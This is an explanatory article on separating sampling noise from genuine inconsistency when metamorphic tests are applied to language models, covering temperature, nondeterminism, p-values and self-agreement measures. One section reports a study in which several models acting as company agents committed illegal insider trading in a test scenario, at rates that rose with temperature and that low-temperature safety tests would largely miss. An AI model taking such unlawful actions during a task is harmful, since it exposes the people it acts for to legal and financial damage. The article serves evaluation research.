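# Separating sampling noise from genuine inconsistency in metamorphic tests of language models

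## What does a metamorphic test check, and why does a random model break its pass-or-fail rule?

Metamorphic testing is a way to find faults in a program when nobody knows what its correct output should be. The tester runs the program on one input, changes that input in a controlled way, runs the program again, and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed the method for ordinary software. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which compose text by picking one word or word-fragment after another, usually partly at random.

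In software testing, an oracle is a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and the oracle problem is the lack of one. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a program that computes sines. Hardly anyone can tell by looking whether −0.5365 is the correct value of sin(12). But sin(x) equals sin(π − x) for every x, so the tester can run the program on 12 and on π − 12 and see whether the results agree, without knowing the correct value of either sine.

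The equation serves here as a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should behave when the input changes in a given way. Chen and his co-authors used a routine that finds the shortest path through a network. In a large network no one can confirm by eye that a path is the shortest, but the distance from a to c must equal the distance from c to a. They planted a fault in the routine, which then returned a distance of 34 for one pair of points, a result that was plausible by itself. They exposed the fault by swapping the endpoints and by querying parts of the path.

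Segura and colleagues state that a program contains a bug if its outputs break the relation. The converse does not hold, since two outputs can satisfy the relation and both be wrong. For a program that always returns the same output for the same input, this rule is sound as long as a correct program would always satisfy the relation. The swapped-endpoints relation, for instance, fails in a network of one-way streets even when the program is correct.

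### A moral question with no answer key

For language models, the usual oracle is a set of inputs labelled by hand. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, argues that people cannot label enough inputs, because models are so sensitive to phrasing that a tester may need millions. But a tester can use one metamorphic relation to check any number of automatically generated pairs. Value judgments add a problem that more labelling cannot solve, because there is no way to get a correct label for a question on which thoughtful people disagree.

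A tester cannot mark a model wrong for either answer to "Is it acceptable to lie to a friend in order to spare their feelings?" *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) includes a similar question, "Should I tell a white lie?", among its 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, in which neither action is clearly preferable. The tester can still require that the answer not depend on trivial details of wording. Suppose the question about the friend is the source prompt, or original version, and the follow-up prompt, or changed version, is "In order to spare a friend's feelings, is it acceptable to lie to them?" Both ask for one word, "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Only the order of the clauses differs, so the answer should stay the same. A relation with that requirement is called an invariance relation. If the tester had changed "lie" to "white lie", a careful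 person might reasonably answer differently, and the fault would be in the relation.

Other relations require the answer to change in a predictable way. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built both kinds of relation into CheckList, a toolkit for testing language software. Changing the name of a city in a tweet about an airline should not change how the program rates the tweet's mood, and adding "You are lame." should not make that rating more positive. Both tests work on unlabelled text. In the friend's case, a tester could ask whether the lie is *un*acceptable and expect "yes" to become "no", or could add that the lie will cost the friend a lot of money and expect approval not to rise.

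Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, used the mirrored form on twenty moral dilemmas, making about 1.35 million calls to ask ten models whether they approved or opposed a course of action. He warns that an audit that asks only once can pass or fail a system for reasons unrelated to its values. He mainly means systematic biases, such as favoring the word "yes" or whichever option comes first. Chance can also affect the result, even when a model has no such bias.

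### The answer distribution

A model may well give different answers when it receives the same source prompt a hundred times, even with the same settings and no memory of earlier calls. Each call after the first is a repeat. The model's answer distribution is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible answer to that prompt. Scherrer and colleagues defined essentially this quantity as "action likelihood", which adds up the probabilities of all the texts that express the same choice. Companies often do not reveal those probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by drawing repeated answers and counting. They also distinguished how undecided a model is within one form of a question from how much its choices change between forms, which a single answer cannot show. Of the 28 models they surveyed, some were undecided on easy questions because their choices changed with the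 wording, while others were undecided regardless of the wording.

Now suppose the model answers "acceptable" 80% of the time to both versions of the friend's question. The rewording has no effect whatever. A tester who calls each prompt once will nevertheless see a flip, a difference between the two recorded answers, whenever one call lands on the majority answer and the other on the minority answer. That can happen in two orders, so the probability is

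$$2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32.$$

Nearly a third of trials end in "violation", by a model that treats the two prompts identically.

Relations that require the answer to change have the same problem. If the mirrored question gets "yes" exactly 20% of the time, as perfect consistency requires, single calls still break the relation in 32% of trials. Similarly, 12% of single-call pairs (0.2 × 0.6) will show "unacceptable" before the change and "acceptable" after it even if mentioning the cost to the friend lowers approval, as the tester expected, from 80% to 60%.

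From here on, the example is a model that does respond to the reordered clauses. It answers "acceptable" 80% of the time to the source prompt and 60% of the time to the follow-up, so single calls to the two prompts disagree in 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44% of trials. Comparing that figure with a few other cases shows how poorly the raw flip rate tracks the effect of a rewording.

| "Acceptable" on source | "Acceptable" on follow-up | Shift, in percentage points | Single calls that disagree |
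|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 32% |
| 80% | 78% | 2 | 33.2% |
| 80% | 60% | 20 | 44% |
| 95% | 75% | 20 | 27.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

The model that moves from 95% to 75% flips less often than the one that stays at 80%, and the model that flips most often is merely undecided. Ranking these five models by flips would therefore get the order badly wrong.

For a model that answers at random, the relation should be restated to require the same distribution of answers, rather than the same answer, which made sense for the shortest-path routine. A single pair of calls cannot show whether the distribution has stayed the same.

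### What a flip can mean

A flip may be due to chance alone, in which case the two prompts have identical answer distributions and the model could just as easily have disagreed with itself if asked the source prompt twice. It may instead reflect a changed answer distribution, as in the running case. Whether the change is large enough to matter depends on what the model is for. A drop from 80% to 78% is a real change that a large enough sample will detect, but few people choosing a model would care about it. A drop to 60% looks like a defect in a system that gives advice, because forty of every hundred users who put the clauses in the second order will read that the lie is unacceptable, compared with twenty of every hundred who use the first order.

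A single flip barely helps to tell these situations apart. One occurs in 44% of trials in the running case and in 32% when the rewording has no effect, so a tester who first thought the two equally likely should, after seeing one flip, put the probability of a real shift at about 58%. Comparing the majority answers from many calls can also miss a real shift. In the running case, the majority answer is "acceptable" both before and after the rewording, so the comparison would show no flip even though a fifth of the probability has moved.

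### Null hypothesis, p-value, confidence interval, power

To separate chance from a real shift, the tester has to run both prompts repeatedly and ask how surprising the results would be if the two prompts had the same answer distribution. That assumption is the null hypothesis. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. Suppose the tester runs each prompt 50 times and gets "acceptable" 40 times on the source and 30 times on the follow-up. A standard approximate calculation gives a p-value of about 0.03. By convention, testers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is at or below a cut-off they fixed beforehand, usually 0.05.

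The p-value describes the data on the assumption that the rewording is harmless, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that the rewording is harmless. It also depends on other assumptions, such as that the calls were independent and that the tester did not try a dozen rewordings and present only the most striking one.

A confidence interval gives more information because it shows the range of shifts reasonably compatible with the data. For the 50 calls, that range is roughly 2 to 38 percentage points. The "95%" usually attached to such an interval means that the procedure would capture the true value 95% of the time over many valid uses, so this particular interval may still miss it.

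Power is the probability, before any data come in, that the test will detect a shift of a stated size. If the true figures are 80% and 60%, a test with 20 calls per prompt has a power of roughly 30%, and one with 50 calls has roughly 60%. When power is low, a test can easily give a reassuring result even if the shift is real. Suppose the tester with 20 calls per prompt gets 16 and 12 "acceptable" answers, the same proportions as before. The p-value is about 0.17 and the interval runs from −8 to +48 points. A report of "no significant difference" would be accurate, but the data would be compatible with both no shift and a very large one.

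Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two studies of a real effect each have 80% power, there is a 32% chance (2 × 0.80 × 0.20) that only one will find a significant result. Two careful teams testing the same rewording on the same model will therefore quite often publish verdicts that look contradictory.

People with statistical training also misread these terms. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statistics teachers, and found errors in every group. One such error was confusing statistical significance with practical importance.

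An experiment on clinical dilemmas shows how much those two can differ. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested three recent models on patient vignettes whose value-laden phrases had been paraphrased at five levels of intensity. Heavier paraphrasing was associated with more flips (p = 0.002), but the correlation was very weak, at 0.046. Average flip rates stayed below 9%, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the original wording, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.58). This is decent evidence against a large effect of wording, but it does not prove that the effect is zero, for the same reason that the tester with 20 calls has proved nothing.

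### How researchers run these tests now

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, reviewed 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models, 70 of which use the tests on the models. They conclude that researchers often run each prompt only once or a few times. With so few runs, a violation may be a genuine defect or random variation, and a relation that seems to hold may fail in further runs.

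In the friend's dilemma, with three pairs of calls, the model that gives 80% on both prompts has a 69% chance of showing at least one flip and failing, while the model that really drops to 60% has an 18% chance of showing no flips and passing. More calls do not help under the same rule, because over ten pairs the unaffected model's chance of failing rises to about 98%.

Zheng and colleagues do not quantify "often", so their survey does not establish how many of the 93 studies have this weakness. Counting them would be hard because researchers do not consistently report how many times they ran each prompt, which Zheng and colleagues also complain about. Their definition of a metamorphic relation still includes the classical rule that a violation indicates a fault, and they withdraw that rule only in their chapter on open problems. Their recommendations there for future work include significance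 tests for violations, repeated runs and comparisons of whole distributions. Testers of simulations and other randomised programs had adopted such methods before language models appeared.

Terragni's group ran about 560,000 tests on three models and found an average failure rate of 18%, but without a baseline we can't tell how much of that is due to chance. On a task with two possible answers, a model that gave its preferred answer 90% of the time, whatever the wording, would produce the same rate with one call per prompt (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Chance probably explains much less than the whole 18%, since many of the tasks were simpler than moral dilemmas and models tend to answer simpler tasks more consistently. The group also checked 937 violations by hand and judged about 62% of them genuine. But a person comparing two recorded outputs can only judge whether they conflict, not whether the source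 prompt would have produced the second output if run again.

Some recent work, such as *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), measures the model's disagreement with itself before interpreting any flips. Zheng and colleagues describe AgentAssay, a framework that adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail when testing AI agents (language models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools).

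## Where does run-to-run variation come from, and does temperature zero remove it?

Most of the variation comes from a step that developers build in on purpose. At each position in its answer, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the software draws one of them at random. A setting called temperature, written T, controls how strongly the draw favors the likeliest tokens. If token *i* has probability $p_i$ at T = 1, then at any other temperature above zero it has probability

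$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

To apply a temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then divides by the total so the results sum to one. Suppose a model gives "acceptable" 80% and "unacceptable" 20% at T = 1. At T = 0.5, squaring the probabilities gives 0.64 and 0.04, so "acceptable" rises to 0.64/0.68, or 94%. As T approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches one, so at "temperature zero" the software picks that token instead of sampling. Many testers use this setting hoping to get the same answer every time.

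The effect of temperature depends heavily on the model. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked openly available models each question of a multiple-choice exam ten times, and counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine of the ten answers matched. Llama-3-8B, a small model, was consistent on 53% of the questions at T = 0.3, 25% at 0.7 and 11% at 1.0. Llama-3.3-70B, roughly nine times larger, fell only from 98% to 94% over the same range. The small model's overall score barely varied between runs at any one temperature (the standard deviation was about half a percentage point), because changes on individual questions cancelled out. They don't cancel out in a metamorphic test, which compares answers to individual prompts.

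### What remains at temperature zero

Even without the random draw, the same prompt often produces different text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the clearest explanation. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

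The order varies with the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The software splits up its sums differently for a small batch than for a large one, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. Two identical requests can therefore get slightly different probabilities. Engineers commonly assumed that the order varies because parallel processors finish their work at unpredictable moments, but when the company multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics chip, the result was identical to the last digit every time.

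Thinking Machines asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 texts gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts diverged further after that. When the company replaced the routines that depended on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the replacement raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. A tester who runs an open model can thus get exact repeatability with a tolerable slowdown, but a customer of a hosted model, one that a company runs on its own servers, is limited to the repeatability the company provides.

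The first word of the Feynman answer was the same in every run, but one-word verdicts on moral questions are more susceptible to these numerical differences. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which measured the differences on several types of chip, found that they hardly affect token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but matter between 0.2 and 0.8, where the probability of a model's answer to a real dilemma may well lie.

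At temperature zero, the differences change a one-word verdict only if the two leading tokens are almost tied. A model that assigns them probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9% can alternate from call to call, while one that assigns 80% and 20% almost never will. So the setting removes nearly all the noise from most prompts but leaves a good deal of it in a few. Those few are also the prompts where a trivial rewording most easily changes the leading answer.

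Temperature zero does not guarantee identical output from hosted models, though the measurements are hard to compare. *The Great Pretender* (2026) reports that, over ten calls per prompt, repeated answers matched exactly in 58.5% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 98.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Answers that differ only by a comma count as a mismatch, so Sonnet did not necessarily reverse its conclusion in the other 41.5%. In *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025), GPT-4.1's pass rate over five temperature-zero runs had a standard deviation of 1 to 4 percentage points, depending on the method under test.

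Some models do not let users choose a temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three identical runs of one such model, GPT-5. Its success rate stayed close to 96%, but it produced the same number of valid test cases every time for only 33 of the 43 requirements. As with the small Llama model, the average varied less than the individual results.

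### Model updates and long answers

During a test, a company can also change the model or the software that runs it. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists silent model updates and replaced low-level routines, along with batching, as reasons identical calls to commercial models can differ. An update matters more to a tester than rounding does because it can permanently shift the answer distribution, and later repeats won't recover the old distribution.

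Detecting a model update also requires separating noise from change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) recorded the token probabilities that GPT-4.1 returned over two weeks for the prompt "x". The probabilities varied between identical requests, partly because successive requests may go to different chips. Because a single changed probability doesn't prove that the model was updated, the paper compares whole samples with a statistical test, much as a tester must when checking the effect of a rewording.

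Many current models reason at length before giving a verdict, so much of the randomness enters during the reasoning. Suppose that a model asked about lying to a friend reasons toward kindness in 60% of calls and toward honesty in 40%, and then almost always gives the matching verdict. Within any one call, the verdict token will have a probability close to 100%. A tester who relies on that probability will conclude that the model is certain, even though its verdicts split about 60 to 40 across calls. At temperature zero, one early rounding difference can still change the rest of the reasoning, just as the Feynman texts diverged after token 103.

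Researchers in Anthropic's fellows program divided reasoning models' errors into systematic and random parts, and found that the random part made up a growing share as tasks got harder and reasoning got longer. They studied task failures, so the result doesn't directly apply to dilemmas without a right answer, but it gives no reason to expect long reasoning to make a model's verdicts consistent across runs. Two runs of an agent can diverge at even more points, because agents act in many steps.

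Open-ended answers can vary a great deal even when nobody touches the prompt. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave eight leading models the same 100 customer comments and asked three questions about them, such as what the customers' main complaints were. They requested ten answers per question from each model, at the companies' default settings, and compared the lists of themes in every pair of answers. Their measure, theme churn, is

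$$1 - \frac{2M}{K_1 + K_2},$$

where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the lengths of the two lists and *M* is the number of themes that match. Two lists of five themes with two in common have a churn of 0.6. The models' averages ran from 0.616 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.877 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so even the steadiest model typically replaced more than half of its list.

The measured level of churn depends on when two differently worded themes count as the same. In a rerun with Fable, average churn was 0.552 under the researchers' main rule, 0.357 under a looser one and 0.812 under a stricter one. Churn is therefore a poor absolute measure of instability, but the large differences between ways of producing the answer remained under every rule they tried. On 1,000 comments, churn for Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 0.765 to 0.104 when the model could consult a permanent list of themes with each comment already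 assigned to one. Bagal and colleagues acknowledge that some of the variation may just have moved to the making of the list. A tester who asks the model to choose between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" avoids much of the noise from comparing free text, including any variation in a second model that grades it.

### Temperature changes the effect as well as the noise

The formula implies that lowering the temperature changes the effect of a rewording as well as the noise. The table applies the formula to one-token verdicts on two questions. The first is the friend's question, where the probability of "acceptable" is 80% on the source prompt and 60% on the follow-up. The second is a nearly tied question, where a rewording moves that probability from 55% to 45%.

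| Temperature | Friend's question | Gap, in points | Nearly tied question | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% → 60% | 20 | 55% → 45% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 94% → 69% | 25 | 60% → 40% | 20 |
| 0.25 | 99.6% → 83.5% | 16 | 69% → 31% | 38 |
| 0 | 100% → 100% | 0 | 100% → 0% | 100 |

At T = 1, rewording has twice as much effect on the friend's question as on the nearly tied one. At temperature zero, the friend's question always passes and the nearly tied question always fails. The model is the same in the top and bottom rows, and only the way the software turns probabilities into answers has changed. As the temperature falls, the gap for the friend's question first grows and then disappears.

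The calculation assumes that each verdict corresponds to one token. If "Acceptable" and "acceptable" are separate tokens with 30% probability each and "unacceptable" has 40%, the model approves in 60% of draws at T = 1 but never at temperature zero. When the model reasons before giving its verdict, temperature affects every token it generates, and there is no simple formula for the effect on the verdict, so the tester has to measure it.

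### The insider-trading study

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, measured the effect of temperature using a published scenario in which a model acting as an agent at a company can engage in illegal insider trading. They ran seven models from 2024 and 2025 at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with 300 calls at each. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of calls at temperature zero and in 53.3% at T = 0.6. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 1.7% to about 30%, with more than half of the increase below T = 0.3. Mistral Small 3.2's rate fell slightly as temperature rose, staying between 59% and 76%.

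Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every setting. The GPT-5 result may not be evidence about temperature at all, because *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* reports that users cannot set that model's temperature.

A safety test of DeepSeek at temperature zero would have missed nine-tenths of the violations that occur at T = 0.6. The 48-point gap between the two samples of 300 is too large to be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 3 points.

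The study's figure for run-to-run variation is harder to interpret because Libert and colleagues don't specify whether it is a standard deviation or the range from the lowest run to the highest. They write that results at a fixed temperature varied by 3 to 10 percentage points across six repeated runs of 300 calls, and that this variation did not correlate with temperature. *Low Temperature Evaluations* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025), an earlier summary of the experiment, gives the same figure, also without specifying which measure it is.

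The difference is important. If the true violation rate is 50%, chance alone gives the result of each run a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{300}} \approx 2.9 \text{ points},$$

and the highest and lowest of six runs will on average lie about 2.5 standard deviations apart, which is roughly 7 points. At a true rate of 5%, the expected range is about 3 points. A range of 10 points or more at a rate of 50% would still turn up in about one set of six runs in seven. Read as ranges, then, the reported figures are about what six runs would show if nothing varied except the luck of the draw.

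If the figures are standard deviations, even the lowest would exceed the 2.9 points that chance can produce, and the highest would be more than three times as large. Something else, such as server load or an update, must then have changed the rates between runs. The first reading seems more likely, because a standard deviation of 3 points around a rate as low as Qwen's 1.7% would require one or two runs far out of line with the others. The violation counts from the six runs would show which reading is correct.

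Libert and colleagues take the variation as evidence that temperature zero does not make an evaluation reproducible. They are right, but their violation rates are better evidence. At temperature zero, DeepSeek's rate was 5.3%, meaning that 16 of 300 identical calls produced a violation. If the setting fixed the output, the rate would have been either 0% or 100%.

They also write that lowering the temperature did not reduce the variation, but this can only be true of averages over 300 calls. Two single calls to DeepSeek would disagree about 10% of the time at temperature zero (2 × 0.053 × 0.947) and 50% of the time at T = 0.6. When a tester compares single answers, using temperature zero removes four-fifths of the disagreement and most of the behavior the test was meant to find.

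Studies of problem-solving had been more reassuring. Renze, in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, tested nine models on multiple-choice problems and found no significant effect on performance between temperatures 0 and 1. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models* (2025) found that the effects differed by skill and that larger models tolerated higher temperatures before their performance changed markedly. These results are compatible with DeepSeek's. Lowering the temperature changes little when a model already strongly favors the right answer, and gains on some questions can offset losses on others, which cannot happen when a violation rate is measured in a single scenario.

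### Which temperature to test at

To measure how often users will get different advice because of how they phrased their request, the tester should use the temperature at which the product runs. Libert and colleagues chose T = 0.7 for their main experiments for this reason. Where companies deploy the same model at different temperatures, Henselmans and Prinzhorn recommend testing across the whole range, which takes more runs but is hard to avoid for a model like DeepSeek. If users get the company's default setting, the tester should use it too, even if the company doesn't disclose its value.

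For a one-token verdict, a temperature-zero test shows only which answer is most probable and whether the rewording changes that. This is enough if the product also runs at temperature zero, provided that the test includes repeats to catch near-ties. For any other product, the tester also needs to know how much the probability moved, which the test cannot show. A shift from 51% to 49% reverses the verdict just as a shift from 99% to 1% does, and the shift in the friend's question doesn't change the verdict at all.

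Testers who can see the token probabilities can do better for one-token verdicts by reading both distributions directly and using the formula to calculate the gap at any temperature. They should still make several calls, because the reported probabilities also vary between calls.

Identical answers at temperature zero are also weaker evidence of stability than they look. Bagal and colleagues point out that ten runs without variation do not prove that the model's answers never vary. If a model gives a minority answer in 5% of calls, that answer will not appear in a set of ten calls about 60% of the time.

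### Interleaved and independent calls

Suppose a tester makes 50 calls with the source prompt and then 50 with the follow-up, a harmless rewording. During the test, changes on the company's side steadily lower the model's approval of lying from 80% to 60%, whichever prompt is used. The source prompt will average about 75% and the follow-up about 65%, so the rewording will appear to lower approval by about 10 points. If the tester alternates between the two prompts, the drift affects both almost equally and produces an apparent difference of only about 0.2 points. Choosing at random which prompt goes first in each pair removes that difference on average.

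*Belief-State Engine* ran the methods it compared on the same day, which helps against slow changes but not against a midday update or an evening rush of traffic. Interleaving the calls for the two prompts protects against both. It also lets the tester split the data at a known update and compare the prompts on each side of it. It makes sense to keep the two calls of a pair close together and spread the pairs over several hours or days, so that the result does not depend on the state of the servers at one moment.

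Running calls at once rather than one at a time may also affect variation, though the evidence is thin. In the customer-feedback study, Claude Fable 5's churn was 0.616 with many calls at once and 0.552 with one at a time. The 95% interval for the second figure extends to 0.616, so chance may explain the difference.

Repeats must also be independent, so that no answer influences another. Each call needs a fresh conversation, because a model that can see its previous answer may repeat it. If the service accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, the tester should vary it between calls.

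A greater danger is a cache that stores the first answer to a prompt and returns it each time the prompt is repeated, so that 50 calls give only as much information as one. For the model that approves 80% of the time on both prompts, there is a 32% chance that the two stored answers differ. The tester will then see 50 approvals for one prompt and none for the other, a highly statistically significant result for a rewording that has no effect. If the stored answers agree, the model will look perfectly consistent. Pinhanez and colleagues ran open models on their own institution's machines partly because commercial services may use caches without disclosing them. Caches that store only the intermediate calculations for a prompt are much less of a problem, since the software still samples a new answer for each call.

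A good record of the calls lets others check most of this. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) gives the date and the three-minute window in which all calls ran, and states that each call was a single message in a fresh conversation. It also lists the model name each service returned, which stayed the same over all 200 calls per model. It marks the default sampling settings as unknown. However, one of the returned names, "mistral-large-latest", can point to a new model after the next release.

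## How often does the model disagree with itself when nothing has changed?

The simplest thing to measure with independent repeats of a prompt is self-agreement, the probability that two of them give the same answer. If the model gives answer *k* with probability $p_k$, both repeats give that answer with probability $p_k^2$, so self-agreement is $\sum_k p_k^2$. In the friend's question, self-agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 for the source prompt and 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 for the follow-up.

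Cross-agreement is the probability that one answer to the source matches one answer to the follow-up. It equals $\sum_k p_k q_k$, where $q_k$ is the follow-up's probability of giving answer $k$. Here that is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The remaining 44% is the raw flip rate.

Excess disagreement is the average self-agreement of the two prompts minus their cross-agreement. Here that is 0.60 minus 0.56, or 0.04. Of the 44% disagreement between the prompts, 40 points are noise, because the model disagrees with itself that often when the same prompt is repeated. The other 4 points come from the difference between the prompts.

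Multiplying out a square shows what the excess measures:

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\Big) - \sum_k p_k q_k = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

The right-hand side is half the squared distance between the two answer distributions. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if the distributions are identical. When there are two possible answers, one probability rises by as much as the other falls, so the excess is the square of the shift. The model that moves from 80% to 60% and the one that moves from 95% to 75% have very different flip rates but the same excess, 0.04. The model that answers 50–50 on both prompts has an excess of zero.

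Squaring also makes sizable shifts look tiny. A shift of 20 percentage points gives an excess of 4 points, and a shift of 2 gives 0.04. An excess of 4 points therefore means 20 fewer approvals per hundred users, not 4. Reports for people who will use the model should give the shift itself and keep the excess for separating the effect of wording from noise.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) applied the same subtraction to 25 models working as judges, which grade text with a label or a score. Each judge assessed each item twice under each of two wordings of the instructions. The researchers subtract in the opposite order, so their figures are negative where the excess is positive. When the judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, the excess averaged 18 points, compared with about 3 points when they chose the more relevant of two passages. The wider scale accounts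 for much of the gap, since merging the five ratings into "high" and "low" cut the coherence figure to about 7 points.

### Both prompts need repeats

Many testers repeat only the source prompt and subtract its self-disagreement from the flip rate. The result depends on which version they treat as the source, and that choice is arbitrary. In the running case, two answers to the source prompt disagree 32% of the time, so this method attributes 44 − 32 = 12 points to the rewording. If the tester had started from the version that gets 60%, its self-disagreement would be 48%, and the same pair of prompts would yield 44 − 48 = −4 points, as if the model were more consistent when the prompt is reworded than when it is repeated.

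The one-sided difference contains an extra term:

$$\sum_k p_k^2 - \sum_k p_k q_k = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2 + \frac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 - \sum_k q_k^2\Big).$$

The first part on the right is the excess. The second part, 8 points here, is half the gap in self-agreement between the two prompts, and its sign depends on which prompt the tester used as the source. Averaging the two one-sided results, +12 and −4, gives the correct excess of 4 points.

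In the worst case, repeating only the source prompt can hide a large effect. Suppose the model is split 50–50 on the source prompt and always answers "acceptable" on the follow-up. The raw flip rate and the source's self-disagreement are both 50%, so the difference is zero. It would also be zero for any other follow-up with the same two possible answers. With repeats of both prompts, the excess is 25 points. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated only the original version of their puzzles and warn that such a control is not a universal bound.

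Two wordings of a prompt can differ a lot in self-agreement for reasons unrelated to judgment. When Claude Sonnet chose between passages in the JudgeSense study, it agreed with itself 68.5% of the time under one wording and 89.3% under the other. A tester who repeated only one wording would have missed this gap of about 21 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues count an unreadable reply as a disagreement, and one wording produced unreadable replies in 33% of calls, compared with 12% for the other. They conclude that the result is not evidence of sensitivity to wording.

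### What a low self-agreement does to the excess

When a model often disagrees with itself on the same prompt, rewording the prompt can add little further disagreement. If the model has two possible answers and the same self-agreement *S* on both prompts, the largest possible excess disagreement is 2*S* − 1. At a self-agreement of 0.52, the most a rewording can do is change a 60–40 split between the answers to 40–60, which gives an excess of 4 points. The limit is 36 points at a self-agreement of 0.68, and 100 points for a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

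Bellibatlu and colleagues saw the effect when they ran one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, in two ways. When they called the model directly, its coherence ratings had 99.8% self-agreement and 79.2% cross-agreement. When they used an agent harness, software that sent the items in batches of fifty and did not let them set the temperature, self-agreement fell to 68.4% and cross-agreement to 56.0%. Raw disagreement between wordings more than doubled, from about 21% to 44%, but the excess over self-disagreement fell from 20.6 to 12.4 points. A tester who had not repeated any prompts would have concluded that the harness made Haiku far more sensitive to wording.

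The researchers treat a small excess at low self-agreement as uninformative and do not interpret any result where self-agreement is below 0.90. This makes sense for judges that are supposed to be reproducible and, with one exception, run at temperature zero. It would be a poor rule for moral dilemmas, because with two possible answers, a self-agreement of 0.90 requires a split of about 95 to 5. The rule would exclude the friend's question and most others on which a model is undecided.

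The small excess correctly describes how far apart the answers are at the settings the tester used, which is what matters to users of a product with those settings. It does not show how far apart they would be with less noise. Measuring that requires running the model at a lower temperature, and the tester should expect the effect to change along with the noise.

### The floor must use the same statistic as the flips

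The noise floor is the flip rate to expect if the rewording had no effect, and it depends on what the tester counts as a flip. Suppose a model gives its minority answer with probability *r*, whatever the wording. Two single runs disagree with probability $2r(1-r)$. Three runs fail to be unanimous with probability

$$1 - (1-r)^3 - r^3 = 3r(1-r),$$

which is always one and a half times as high. Some testers instead take the majority answer from three runs of the source as a reference and compare one run of the follow-up with it. The minority answer wins a vote of three with probability $m = 3r^2 - 2r^3$, so the new run departs from the majority with probability $r(1-m) + m(1-r)$. This is lower than the two-run figure because the vote removes some of the noise on one side.

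| What the tester counts | Formula | r = 5% | r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two single runs disagree | $2r(1-r)$ | 9.5% | 32% |
| Three runs are not unanimous | $3r(1-r)$ | 14.25% | 48% |
| One new run departs from a three-run majority | $r(1-m)+m(1-r)$ | 5.7% | 26.2% |
| Two three-run majorities differ | $2m(1-m)$ | 1.4% | 18.6% |

All the rows describe the same model and the same harmless rewording, yet at *r* = 5% the largest figure is ten times the smallest. With more than two possible answers, the first two formulas become $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$ and $1 - \sum_k p_k^3$.

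Taking the flip rate from one row and the floor from another can hide a real effect. Suppose a rewording raises the probability of the minority answer from 5% to 12%, and the tester compares single follow-up runs with a three-run majority. The flip rate will be about 12.6%, more than twice the correct floor of 5.7%. But if the tester uses the share of non-unanimous triples as the floor, as *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* does, the floor is 14.25% and the effect looks like noise. Comparing flips between single runs with a floor computed from majorities causes the opposite error. A harmless rewording then produces a flip rate of 9.5% against a floor of 1.4%, so noise looks like a real effect.

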